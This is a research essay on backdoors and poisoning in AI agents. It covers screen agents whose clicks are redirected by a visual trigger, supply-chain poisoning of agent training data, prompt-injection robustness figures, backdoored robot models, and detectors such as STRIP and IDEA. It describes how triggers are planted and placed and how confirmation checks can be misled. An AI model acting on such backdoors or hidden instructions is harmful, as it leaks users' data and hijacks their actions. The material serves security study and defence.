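Suppose the agent clicks a seller's product picture with a small patch of noise in one corner, while the unpoisoned copy of the agent clicks the search box instead. Ye and colleagues in effect ran this comparison on a whole benchmark, and the unpoisoned copies hardly ever clicked the patch. Such a large difference between the copies suggests that the cause is in the weights.

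The clean copy has to be the same model, because computed pictures often work on only one model. Pictures that Zhang, Li and colleagues computed for OS-Atlas-Base-7B never worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B. An investigator who used LLaVA as the clean copy would see it behave well and wrongly conclude that OS-Atlas had a backdoor. Using the parent model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from which OS-Atlas was fine-tuned, could lead to the same mistake. In one comparison, pictures computed for OS-Atlas worked on Qwen2-VL only 19.17% of the time.

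The test also can't show that a model has no backdoor. If both copies click the banner, the suspect model may still have a backdoor that a different picture would activate. And sometimes there is no clean copy to compare it with.

### Why ranking instructions may not stop a trigger

Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that agents may need training to prioritise legitimate instructions, much as people learn to recognise phishing e-mails. A developer can do this with examples in which text on a page conflicts with the user's request and the correct action follows the request. This addresses prompt injection directly, because the model can learn to follow the user's instruction instead of the injected one.

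The backdoored model has learned a rule about where to click when a patch of noise is present. Training it to prefer the user's words over the page's words does not train it to unlearn that rule, because the patch contains no words. If the poison is in the model's vision part, the model may already be following the user's instruction if it misidentifies the patch as the search box.

That argument is an inference, because none of these studies trained a poisoned screen agent to rank instructions and then tested the trigger. The closest test used computed pictures on unpoisoned models, and it relied on a prompt rather than training to make the agent rank instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues told the agent to follow only its user and ignore injected instructions, and the attack's success rate on one website fell from 60.75% to 60.21%. Further training might weaken a backdoor by accident, though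 poison in the vision part largely survived Ye and colleagues' clean training.

Other defences also work better against some causes than others. Adding random noise to uploaded pictures cut the same 60.75% to 11.84%, but made the pictures visibly worse. The noise works because computed pictures rely on exact pixel values, and it might not affect a trigger trained to survive it. Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that reads only the user's request and the agent's next action, so that a malicious picture cannot influence it. It could catch a program that opens an unwanted website, but it could hardly judge a click at (0.25, 0.60) without seeing what is there.

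Extra checks can make an agent more vulnerable to a changing screen, since Qian and colleagues found that forced delays for reasoning gave the attacker more time. Looking at the screen again immediately before the tap would probably help more.

### How well current models resist injected text

Developers now publish figures on how well their models resist prompt injection, and the newer figures are much better. But a model with a backdoor could still score perfectly if the test didn't contain its trigger.

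For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the attack success rate depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

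Opus 5, from July 2026, did far better. The Decoder reports that, according to the model's system card, no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 3 in 100 got through. The companies used different tests, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

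Independent evidence is mixed. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 e-mails failed to make an assistant running Opus 4.6 leak a secret file. The same model did badly in the screen test, but here the attackers could send only e-mails, and the assistant had instructions not to reply. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

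## What an attacker gains when the task does not matter

A universal redirect can look like the worst backdoor an agent could have, because it works in any task that brings the trigger onto the screen. The argument that it is a graver threat than a narrower backdoor has five premises:

1. A poisoned model can reach ordinary users.
2. Attackers can put pictures on the screens that agents read.
3. The attacker does not need to know what the user asked for.
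4. The agent clicks with the user's permissions.
5. Some single clicks do lasting harm.

Each of the five premises is true at least some of the time. The argument's weakness is that all five have to be true of the same click, and strangers can't put pictures on most pages where one click does lasting harm.

### How much poison it takes

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish needed about 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage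 of the training data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mostly determined the result, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Poisoning is therefore easier than it had seemed, but printing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than redirecting a click. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent act, or whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, rather than getting enough of them in, because an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

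In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a large collection of web text and trained three small models on it. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker.

Each agent got 32 tries at every prompt, and the attack counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. With the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that users might type themselves. It succeeded on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent reads. The 10.5% figure is the better guide to a redirect, because a redirect also requires the attacker to plant the trigger. Both figures rose with model size, so larger models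 may be more vulnerable.

The number of poisoned documents was also far above 250, since 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. With 2,500 documents, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, measured in a single training run.

These are all text backdoors, and none of the studies measured the fewest examples needed to plant a visual redirect. Ye and colleagues reached a success rate of nearly 90% by poisoning 5% of their grounding data through the model's vision part. That is about 3,300 examples, which is a lot to slip into someone else's dataset unnoticed but not many for an attacker who publishes the dataset.

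### Ways into the agent supply chain

An attacker can also poison a later stage. Developers often fine-tune a finished open model on recordings of agents carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the recordings, the open model, and the websites where developers make the recordings. In most of their tests, the backdoor sent the user's information to the attacker's server.

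A small number of poisoned examples was enough to cause leaks in nearly all tasks. For agents that handle retail requests through software tools, 80 examples caused a leak in 1.02% of tasks, and 100 caused one in 97.13%. For web agents, 454 examples, or 1% of the data, caused a leak in 99.1% of tasks.

The backdoor also persisted when the attacker started by poisoning the open model. Agents built on a heavily poisoned model still leaked data in more than 90% of the tool tasks and all of the web tasks after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

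The attack through websites is the most interesting one for redirecting an agent. Developers save money by having a strong agent browse the web and then training a smaller agent on what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions on pages that the strong agent visited. The strong agent sometimes obeyed them, and the smaller agent learned to do the same from the recordings. On web tasks, the smaller agent then leaked data 91.65% of the time when it met the same hidden text, up from 41% before this training.

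Someone who owns a website could therefore use the same pages to plant a backdoor and display its trigger. Nobody has shown that this works for a redirect. It would require the strong agent to click the trigger during many unrelated tasks, and the developer to keep the recordings of those failed tasks.

An attacker with a copy of the weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a hidden payload in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique needs no retraining. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot such edits.

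Checking where a model came from offers limited protection against backdoors. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that records of origin do not establish that a model behaves safely. A digital signature, for example, can show that nobody altered a file after its publisher signed it, but a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a model that already contains the backdoor.

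### Putting the trigger in front of agents

Attackers could plausibly get triggers onto the screens that agents read, because anyone can buy an advert, upload a profile picture or list a product for sale. But Ye and colleagues pasted their triggers directly onto screenshots and did not test uploading them to a real shop or advertising network, which would usually crop and compress a picture before showing it. The redirect still worked well when they halved or doubled the resolution of the screenshots, so ordinary resizing might not stop it, but a very faint trigger might not survive compression.

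An attacker who buys adverts would waste most of the money, because the trigger does nothing to human visitors or to agents built on other models. If 1 in 1,000 visitors to a page is an agent with the poisoned model, the attacker pays for 1,000 views to get one chance at a click. The attack makes more sense where showing the picture is free, as with an avatar or a product listing, or where the attacker knows that many visitors are agents with the poisoned model.

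High-stakes pages rarely contain pictures from strangers. A site has no reason to show adverts on the page where people confirm a bank transfer or change a password. Shops, social networks and e-mail are much more exposed, but a stray click usually does less harm there.

### A card number in the wrong place

The claim that the attacker need not know the task has the best support, since the redirect in *VisualTrap* carried over to tasks that played no part in the poisoning. But the task still affects what a redirected step does, because the planner chooses the type of action. Suppose a user asks a modular agent to buy a laptop, and the agent has reached the payment form of an online marketplace. The planner's output is correct:

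(A, D) = (type the card number, "the card number field")

Without a trigger, the grounder finds the field:

C = grounder(I, D) = (0.40, 0.35)

Now suppose that the page also has a chat window for questions to the seller, and that the seller's avatar in that window contains the trigger. The description is the same, but the grounder returns the position of the avatar:

C_p = grounder(I + δ, D) = (0.85, 0.80)

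The finished action is (A, C_p), so the agent types the card number at (0.85, 0.80). If clicking the avatar puts the cursor in the message box, the number goes into the chat. If the planner then presses Enter to submit the form, the agent may send the number to the seller.

This example is an inference from the formula. Ye and colleagues write the hijacked action as (A, C_p), but they did not test typing into the wrong field. Kou and colleagues planted a backdoor that affects typing, and it worked on 858 of 1,000 triggered steps. However, their backdoor makes the agent type the attacker's text, whereas in this example the agent types the user's own secret where the attacker can read it.

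The attacker in this example also needs a fair amount of luck. The seller's avatar has to be on the payment page, and clicking it has to select a text box that the seller can read. The click also has to come at the right time, because a minute earlier it would have captured only a search term. On most payment pages the typed number would not be entered anywhere, and the next screenshot would show the planner an empty field. Some agents can issue the click and the typing together, in which case the planner can't catch the mistake before the number is typed.

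### What a single click can do

A website usually can't distinguish a redirected click from one the user wanted. The agent works in a browser or on a phone where the user is already signed in, so its clicks have the user's authority. Kou and colleagues write that screen agents increasingly operate privileged systems in places such as banks and hospitals, though they give no figures.

That authority matters only if the agent clicks something that requires it. Clicking a seller's picture opens a product page, which anyone can open without signing in. The page where a user grants an app access to an account would be more useful to an attacker, and it often shows a logo chosen by the app's developer. But clicking the logo grants nothing, because the backdoor redirects the click to the trigger, which is the logo itself, and not to the button beside it that grants access.

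With IAG, the attacker could name the button itself as the target but would have to alter the entire image. That attack failed on most web screens.

Some single actions do lasting damage. Boisvert and colleagues list several that a backdoor could use where an agent can't send data out directly, including changing permissions, deleting data and e-mailing sensitive material. In some programs, one click can delete a file or publish a draft. However, those buttons are part of the program, so an outside attacker can rarely put a trigger on them. The same is true of the "Accept All" button in *VisualTrap*.

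The redirect is most useful to an attacker when the picture is itself clickable, as in most adverts. The click then does whatever the advertiser arranged, such as opening a page or starting a download. This can lead to serious harm, but usually only after at least one more step.

### Reach and harm

The number of clicks a backdoor can redirect is a poor measure of the damage it does. A rough formula is

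harms = tasks × share within reach × success rate × share of activations that do damage

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks and the trigger for a universal redirect appears in all of them. A narrow backdoor in the same agents targets 2% of the tasks, such as payments to suppliers.

| | Universal redirect | Narrow backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within reach | 10,000 | 200 |
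| Success rate | 90% | 95% |
| Activations | 9,000 | 190 |
| Share that do damage | 1% | 80% |
| Harms | 90 | 152 |

The redirect hijacks 47 times as many tasks as the narrow backdoor but does less damage. The two would do equal damage if about 1 in 59 of the redirected clicks were harmful, instead of 1 in 100. Which backdoor does more damage therefore depends on the share of redirected clicks that are harmful, which none of the studies of redirects measured.

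The table overstates the harm from the redirect because it assumes the trigger appears in every task, which no trigger does. If the trigger appeared in a tenth of tasks, the redirect would cause 9 harms. The table also counts all harms equally, although a payment to the wrong account is usually worse than an unwanted download.

The comparison also understates the harm from the redirect by assuming that the attacker places the trigger at random. An attacker can wait until the model is in use and then show the trigger only where a click is likely to do damage. If the trigger appeared in just 500 tasks and half of the redirected clicks did damage, the redirect would cause 225 harms, more than the narrow backdoor.

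Probably the best argument for calling the redirect the graver threat is that the attacker can choose the target after training and change it at will, whereas a narrow backdoor requires choosing the target before training. But to choose well, the attacker has to know what agents do on a given page, and the redirect was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Fraud against advertisers needs less of this knowledge. If a website's owner is paid for each click on an advert, nearly every redirected click earns money, though very little.

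### Whether anyone would stop it

One objection is that the planner or the user would notice that the agent had abandoned its task. In a relevant test, Boisvert and colleagues replaced the data leak with a backdoor that sends the agent to the attacker's website. This differs from making the agent click on the trigger, because the trigger is text and the destination is fixed, but the agent abandons the user's task in both cases. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agents completed 5% of their tasks. In other web tests with the same share of poisoned data and an ordinary-looking trigger, the agents leaked data in 90.9% to 98.2% of tasks and completed 14.1% to 16.0%.

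A user may not notice a leak, whereas a redirected click is much harder to hide. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, gives the example of a product manager who asks an agent to draft a strategy memo. The agent reads a blog post that contains the trigger, sends the manager's confidential figures to the attacker, and then delivers the memo as requested.

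Noticing the click doesn't undo it and may not prevent the next one. If the planner asks for the search box again while the trigger is still on the screen, the grounder will probably return the trigger again. Clicking the browser's Back button could fail for the same reason, because the agent has to find that button in the screenshot. A planner that scrolls away or uses a keyboard shortcut would avoid the trigger, but one that keeps retrying would get stuck. That would annoy the user but do little for an attacker who wants to steal something. According to Kou and colleagues, agents in privileged systems often run with nobody watching.

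A second objection is that serious actions require confirmation. Hu and colleagues recommend this as a defence, along with limits on what an agent may do and automatic checks on each action before it runs. These measures work whatever the trigger is and would block many of the worst outcomes.

Confirmation prompts depend on what the user sees. In a modular agent, the easiest thing to show is the planner's description, such as "click the search box". That description is correct even when the grounder is about to click somewhere else, so the user would approve the wrong action. Showing the actual click position on the screenshot avoids this problem. A more basic limit is that most systems would not ask the user to confirm a click on a product picture, because it looks harmless.

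One click rarely completes a fraud, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Stealing money usually takes several correct steps in a row, and after the first click the planner still works from the user's instruction. The attacker's best option is to use that click to send the agent to a website the attacker owns, with a trigger on every page. If each redirected click worked 90% of the time and the clicks were independent, five in a row would succeed about 59% of the time.

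Even there, the attacker controls only where the agent clicks. The planner determines what to type, and nothing in its plan calls for entering a password on an unplanned page. The attacker could add a convincing fake login page or a prompt injection, but the fraud would then depend on deceiving the planner, and the backdoor would only bring the agent to the page.

### Real attacks so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attack that used a screen agent with a backdoor in its weights. Security researchers have warned about related dangers. For example, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

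The closest real case came to light in late November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims is unknown and may be much smaller.

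Three of the five models target coding agents. When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the agent receives a hidden order to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase is "What is", and people had downloaded the three models 482 times.

This attack hides an instruction in the chat template, a small program in the model file that formats each conversation before the model processes it. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a backdoor by the definition used here. It is closer to a prompt injection that comes with the model.

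These attackers chose a trigger that would come up in requests on almost any subject, so they too did not need to know the task. Users supply the trigger themselves, and it makes the agent run a script, which can do lasting harm by itself. Redirecting a click doesn't depend on the task either, but users don't supply the trigger for it, and the click can't do lasting harm by itself.

In a separate case that month, the files of a supposed language model contained a password-stealing program and no real weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

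The absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried a redirect. Düzgün looked for malicious templates and for programs hidden after the weights, and such a scan would miss a rule trained into the weights. Victims might also not report anything, since a single redirected click looks much like the mistakes screen agents already make.

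## Robots whose task is overridden by a trigger

The same distinction applies to robots, where the output is a movement instead of a click. Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on these models, write each command to a robot arm as seven numbers:

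a = f(I, X) = (three changes of position, three changes of rotation, gripper setting)

Here I stands for the camera images and X for the instruction. The model issues a command, receives new images and repeats the process, often hundreds of times in one task. One wrong command moves the arm only slightly, so an attacker who wants a specific outcome has to control the robot for many steps.

A trigger can make the robot fail in no particular way, perform one fixed action a*, or carry out a different task X* from start to finish. The last two have simple formulas:

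fixed action: f(I + δ, X) = a*

replacement task: f(I + δ, X) = f(I, X*) at every step

The user's instruction X does not appear on the right-hand side of either formula. Undirected failure has no such formula because the attacker accepts any wrong movement, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier.

### Failing in no particular way

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that changes how the model's vision component represents the trigger. When the trigger is in view, the rest of the model receives features unlike those it was trained on, and the robot's movements become incoherent.

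The main tests used OpenVLA, an open robot model, in the simulated benchmark LIBERO. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The robot completed 93.3% to 100% of its tasks without the trigger and 0% to 5% with it. After the model was trained further on a different group of tasks, the attack still scored between 71.2% and 100%.

The arm's path started normally and then drifted away from the task, which an observer could mistake for ordinary clumsiness. The result doesn't show that the model ignored its instruction, because the arm may have been reaching for the right object and missing. The attacker can make the task fail but can't choose what the robot does instead. The paper leaves targeted attacks, which would allow that choice, to future work.

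Another problem with counting failures, Li and colleagues point out, is that robots also fail without any attack. A model with no backdoor that fails 40% of its tasks would still score 40% on a simple count.

### Stopping, whatever the instruction

An earlier study, *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (He, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), put a backdoor in agents that follow written directions through a house. These agents choose the next point on a route instead of issuing motor commands. The backdoor made them perform one fixed action, stopping, when they saw a yoga ball, a wall painting or a door.

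Both agents stopped every time one of these triggers was in view. In a further test, one agent stopped every time even when the directions stressed going past the yoga ball. The backdoors hardly affected ordinary navigation. On routes without the trigger, this agent reached its destination 66.2% of the time with the yoga ball backdoor, compared with 65.9% for a clean copy.

The agents moved through scans of real houses, and no physical robot was tested. The researchers kept the agents on routes that passed the trigger, so the 100% covers only cases where an agent saw it. The main yoga ball test used 52 instructions, 40 of them ChatGPT paraphrases, so the range of requests was narrow.

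To plant the backdoor, He and colleagues made the vision part represent the trigger much as the text part represents the word "Stop". This resembles the explanation suggested earlier for redirected clicks, in which a poisoned vision part misleads a model that otherwise follows its instructions.

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, planted a similar backdoor in π0, another open robot model, to drive a simulated arm to one fixed pose. With everyday triggers such as an upturned cup, the robot failed 57.8% to 100% of its tasks. The researchers counted every failed task as a successful attack, so these figures don't show how often the arm reached the pose.

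### A warehouse and a road

A fixed action can be a nuisance in one place and dangerous in another. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops suddenly, with another robot 2 metres behind it. If both brake equally hard, the second robot avoids a collision as long as

gap ≥ speed × reaction time

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it needs a gap of only 0.3 metres. The aisle stays blocked until someone restarts the first robot, which might take ten minutes.

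Suppose a self-driving car with the same backdoor is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway and brakes to a halt. Another car is 40 metres behind, moving at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and so needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, the second hits the first at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour.

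The trigger, the action and the attack success rate could be identical in both cases, so the success rate is a poor measure of the harm. As with a redirected click, the attacker can choose where the action happens by placing the trigger there. Stopping a robot can also be costly without hurting anyone, as in He and colleagues' example of an attacker who halts one in a production plant.

### The override as a safeguard

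He and colleagues also suggest using the override for protection. A household robot could stop before entering a bedroom or a room full of valuables, whatever it had been told to do. A rule the owner knows about isn't hidden, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

It would still have some of a backdoor's weaknesses. A thief who took down the painting would remove the protection, and a prankster who hung a copy in the hallway could strand the robot there.

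The robot might also stop for objects that merely resemble the trigger. Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, trained a vision-language model to react to a small icon. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the model reacted to the icon 99.4% of the time and to two lookalikes 99.2% and 99.6% of the time. Lookalikes also set off the attacker's actions in a test where a model planned a robot's movements.

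A trigger can be as specific as an object's orientation. An and colleagues trained a model to react to an upturned cup, and it mostly worked normally when the cup was upright or on its side. Even so, a map of forbidden rooms, enforced by software outside the model, would probably be more dependable than a trigger.

### Carrying out a different task

Li and colleagues found that existing attacks on robot models either caused undirected failures or left the arm motionless. They therefore built BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements the attacker chose. By default, the trigger combines an object in the scene with a particular word in the instruction. The poisoned demonstrations pair this trigger with the movements of a different task.

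In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's sequence 58.4% of the time on average, across three models and four sets of tasks. The average was 81.5% on the easiest set and 28.1% on LIBERO-10, a varied set of longer tasks.

In tests of BackdoorVLA on a real Franka arm, the attacker's task was to put a piece of fried chicken either in the rubbish bin or on a plate. The arm did so in 50.0% of triggered trials on average, and it completed its ordinary tasks in 60.0% of trials without the trigger.

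The default trigger includes a word in the instruction, so the attacker depends on the user to use that word, as with the "wallet" backdoor described earlier. The version triggered by the object alone is closest to a universal redirect, and its average success rate in simulation was 46.2%.

*BEAT* (2025) describes a similar override in an agent that plans household tasks. A user tells the agent to clean the room, but once a knife comes into view, the agent picks it up and puts it on the sofa. The knife need not be related to the user's request.

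More recently, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the training data, compared with 4% for BackdoorVLA's main results. They report that, in simulation on four robot models, their attack outperformed every earlier one they tested.

### Failures chosen in advance

An attacker can also keep the robot's task and choose how it fails. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, trained one model to fail in four ways. The gripper closes too early, closes beside the object, opens too early, or opens beside the place where the object should go. Each failure has its own trigger, an ordinary phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "Based on the task description".

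For the second failure, the rule is roughly

point where the gripper closes = position of the object the user named + Δ

where Δ is an offset chosen by the attacker. The user's instruction still determines the right-hand side, because the robot goes to the object the user named and misses it by a set amount. This makes TrapVLA a precise attack but not an override of the task. The failure looks like an ordinary missed grasp, though it could still do damage if, for example, the robot let go of a hot drink just short of the table.

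In simulation with the model OpenVLA-OFT, the robot failed in the way the attacker chose in 87.2% to 99.4% of triggered trials. Without a trigger, it completed 92.4% to 98.8% of its tasks.

Such small failures can be hard to plant because most of the robot's movements stay normal. In one example, the attack changed only 23 actions. When Liu and colleagues only added altered demonstrations to the training data, OpenVLA-OFT opened its gripper early in at most 1.7% of triggered trials, compared with at least 95.6% when they also trained it on the difference between the normal and altered movements. With another model, π0.5, adding the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as using both methods.

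### Simulation and real arms

Most of these results come from simulation, and the few from real arms are mixed. The table compares attack success rates in percent for the same model in both settings. Li and colleagues reran TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open.

| Attack | Model | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA, fixed action | π0-fast | 94.0 | 20.0 |
| BackdoorVLA, replacement task | π0-fast | 48.2 | 50.0 |
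| TrapVLA, chosen failures | π0.5 | 81.0 to 98.6 | 93.3 to 100 |

The fall in TabVLA's success rate shows that a high rate in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. The other two attacks remained effective on real robots, but were tested on very few tasks. Liu and colleagues tested picking up an eggplant and a cup, with 30 trials for each condition. These tests show that the attacks can work on physical robots, but not that one trigger overrides whatever instruction a user gives.

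### Robots that already neglect their instructions

An and colleagues used visual triggers partly because they found robot models to be "vision-dominant", responding weakly to small changes of wording. They based this on preliminary tests and on *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models in simulation. In its tests, rewriting the instructions lowered the success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average, and most other changes, such as moving the camera, lowered it more.

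That drop is still substantial, ranging from 14.0 to 49.7 points depending on the model. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions similarly ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%, so some models depend a good deal on wording.

Changing what the instruction asks for is a better test of whether a robot follows it. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup anyway.

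In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often three models without backdoors did an old task when given a new instruction in a familiar simulated scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time. The figures were 9.6% and 45.0% for π0, and 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5.

The likely cause is the shortcut described earlier, in which a model learns the task from the picture alone. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot datasets are linguistically unique. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions, and its success rate across 24 simulated tasks was 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

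Not every model ignores the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three of six models moved the arm to the same place whatever the instruction was. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, did respond to a new instruction, but they usually went to where the named object had been during training, even if it had since moved.

### Planting and recognising an override

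If a clean robot already partly ignores its instruction, an override should be harder to recognise. Suppose a robot fetches the soup after a user asks for tomato sauce. A clean OpenVLA-OFT might well make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence of a backdoor. An investigator would have to run the clean-copy test many times, with and without the suspected trigger. An override that produces an unusual action, such as putting a knife on the sofa, would be easier to spot.

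It is less clear that an override is easier to plant in such a robot. Fang and colleagues measured how well a clean OpenVLA-OFT performed with no instruction. The table compares their results with how often BackdoorVLA's object trigger worked on three other models. All figures are percentages from simulation.

| LIBERO tasks | Clean robot, no instruction | Attack on OpenVLA | Attack on SpatialVLA | Attack on π0-fast |
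|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.2 | 98.9 | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| Spatial | 83.2 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | 85.0 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 26.0 |
| Goal | 10.0 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 2.2 |

The Goal tasks all share one scene, so a robot has to use the instruction to know what to do. On these tasks, the object trigger almost never worked on two of the three models. It worked far better on the Object tasks, where the clean robot hardly needed an instruction. One would expect this if an override is easier to plant where the instruction matters less.

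The Long tasks don't fit the pattern, perhaps because long sequences are hard to replace in any case. SpatialVLA's 47.7% on the Goal tasks doesn't fit well either. Visual triggers that only make the robot fail worked at least 98% of the time on the Goal tasks, so the difficult part there seems to be substituting a different task.

A text trigger can work even on a model that neglects its instruction. Such a model can be insensitive to paraphrases and still react strongly to a phrase that an attacker has trained it to recognise. In BackdoorVLA, the trigger word alone succeeded 66.7% of the time, more than the trigger object alone, and TrapVLA uses only phrases as triggers.

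None of these studies planted the same backdoor in two models that differ only in how well they follow instructions, which would be a direct test.

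## Detecting that the instruction has lost control

A universal redirect is useful to an attacker because it sends the agent's click to the same place whatever the instruction is, and a defender can test for this by changing the instruction. A working agent moves its click when the instruction changes. If the click stays where it was, something other than the instruction controls it.

In the laptop search, the backdoored grounder clicks the seller's picture whether it is given the description "the search box" or "the shopping basket icon". A defender who tries both descriptions on the same screenshot can notice this without knowing what the trigger looks like or what the attacker wants.

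To test whether an agent is ignoring its instruction, the new instruction has to ask for something different. Kou and colleagues reworded the instruction in four ways and compared the agent's actions, but this never raised an alarm on any of their backdoored agents. A clean agent should also act the same way when someone rewords a request, so matching actions are not evidence of a backdoor.

### STRIP and the blended digits

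The idea is older than screen agents. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers by changing the picture, since classifiers have no instruction to change.

The example is a digit reader like the one described earlier, except that the square makes the model label any digit as a 7. STRIP checks an image of an 8 by blending many copies of it, each with a different randomly chosen digit. The model normally gives these blended copies various labels, because a mixture of an 8 and a 3 looks like neither digit, but it labels every copy as a 7 if the original image contains the square.

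STRIP turns this into a number using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for one blended copy, the entropy of that copy is

H = − sum over all labels of yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score is the average over the copies. A model that is certain of its answer scores 0, and one that finds all ten digits equally likely scores log₂ 10, or about 3.32. Strictly, the formula measures how sure the model is about each mixture, not whether the labels differ. But a trigger that overrides the picture makes the model sure every time, so a low score suggests a trigger.

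The defender needs only clean images to choose a threshold. Gao and colleagues set it so that 1% of clean images would cause a false alarm. STRIP then missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger, and none with a heart-shaped trigger or in tests on colour photographs and traffic signs. For the traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took about 5.

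STRIP works best when the trigger works on every input. A source-specific backdoor, which works only on inputs from certain classes, can escape it, presumably because blending in a picture of the wrong class sometimes deactivates the backdoor. Gao and colleagues planted such a backdoor and found that clean and triggered images still generally had different entropies. However, a defender who has never seen a triggered image would not know where to set the entropy threshold, a problem Gao and colleagues left to future work.

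STRIP did poorly on most of the screen agents that Kou and colleagues tested. It detected 93.7% of triggered steps for the fixed-click backdoor, but only 16.9% for the one that clicks on its trigger and even fewer for the other three. Their version of STRIP measured how certain the agent was about the type of action. "Click" is a common answer on clean screens too, which may partly explain the low detection rates.

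*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description, by changing the text instead of the picture. Changing the descriptions of the possible labels had little effect on how well triggered pictures matched them. This test is closer to what a screen agent needs, although the text in CLIP describes labels and does not set a task.

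### How IDEA examines a step

Kou and colleagues built IDEA (Intent-Dominance Evidence Audit), a detector for screen agents. It checks each step before the software carries out the action. The defender needs the model's weights and a collection of clean steps, but no examples of attacks.

IDEA measures what Kou and colleagues call the decision state, the numbers in the model's last layer from which the model produces the start of its action. Their main test model has 2,048 of these numbers. Measuring this state instead of comparing clicks gives a finer result, because the state can change by a little or a lot.

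To measure the influence of the instruction, IDEA finds up to four other labelled elements on the screen and replaces the instruction with ones that name them, such as "Click on the 'Basket' element". It discards any substitute that does not make the agent more likely to click the named element. It then records the median distance the state moves across the remaining substitutes, which should be large on a clean step.

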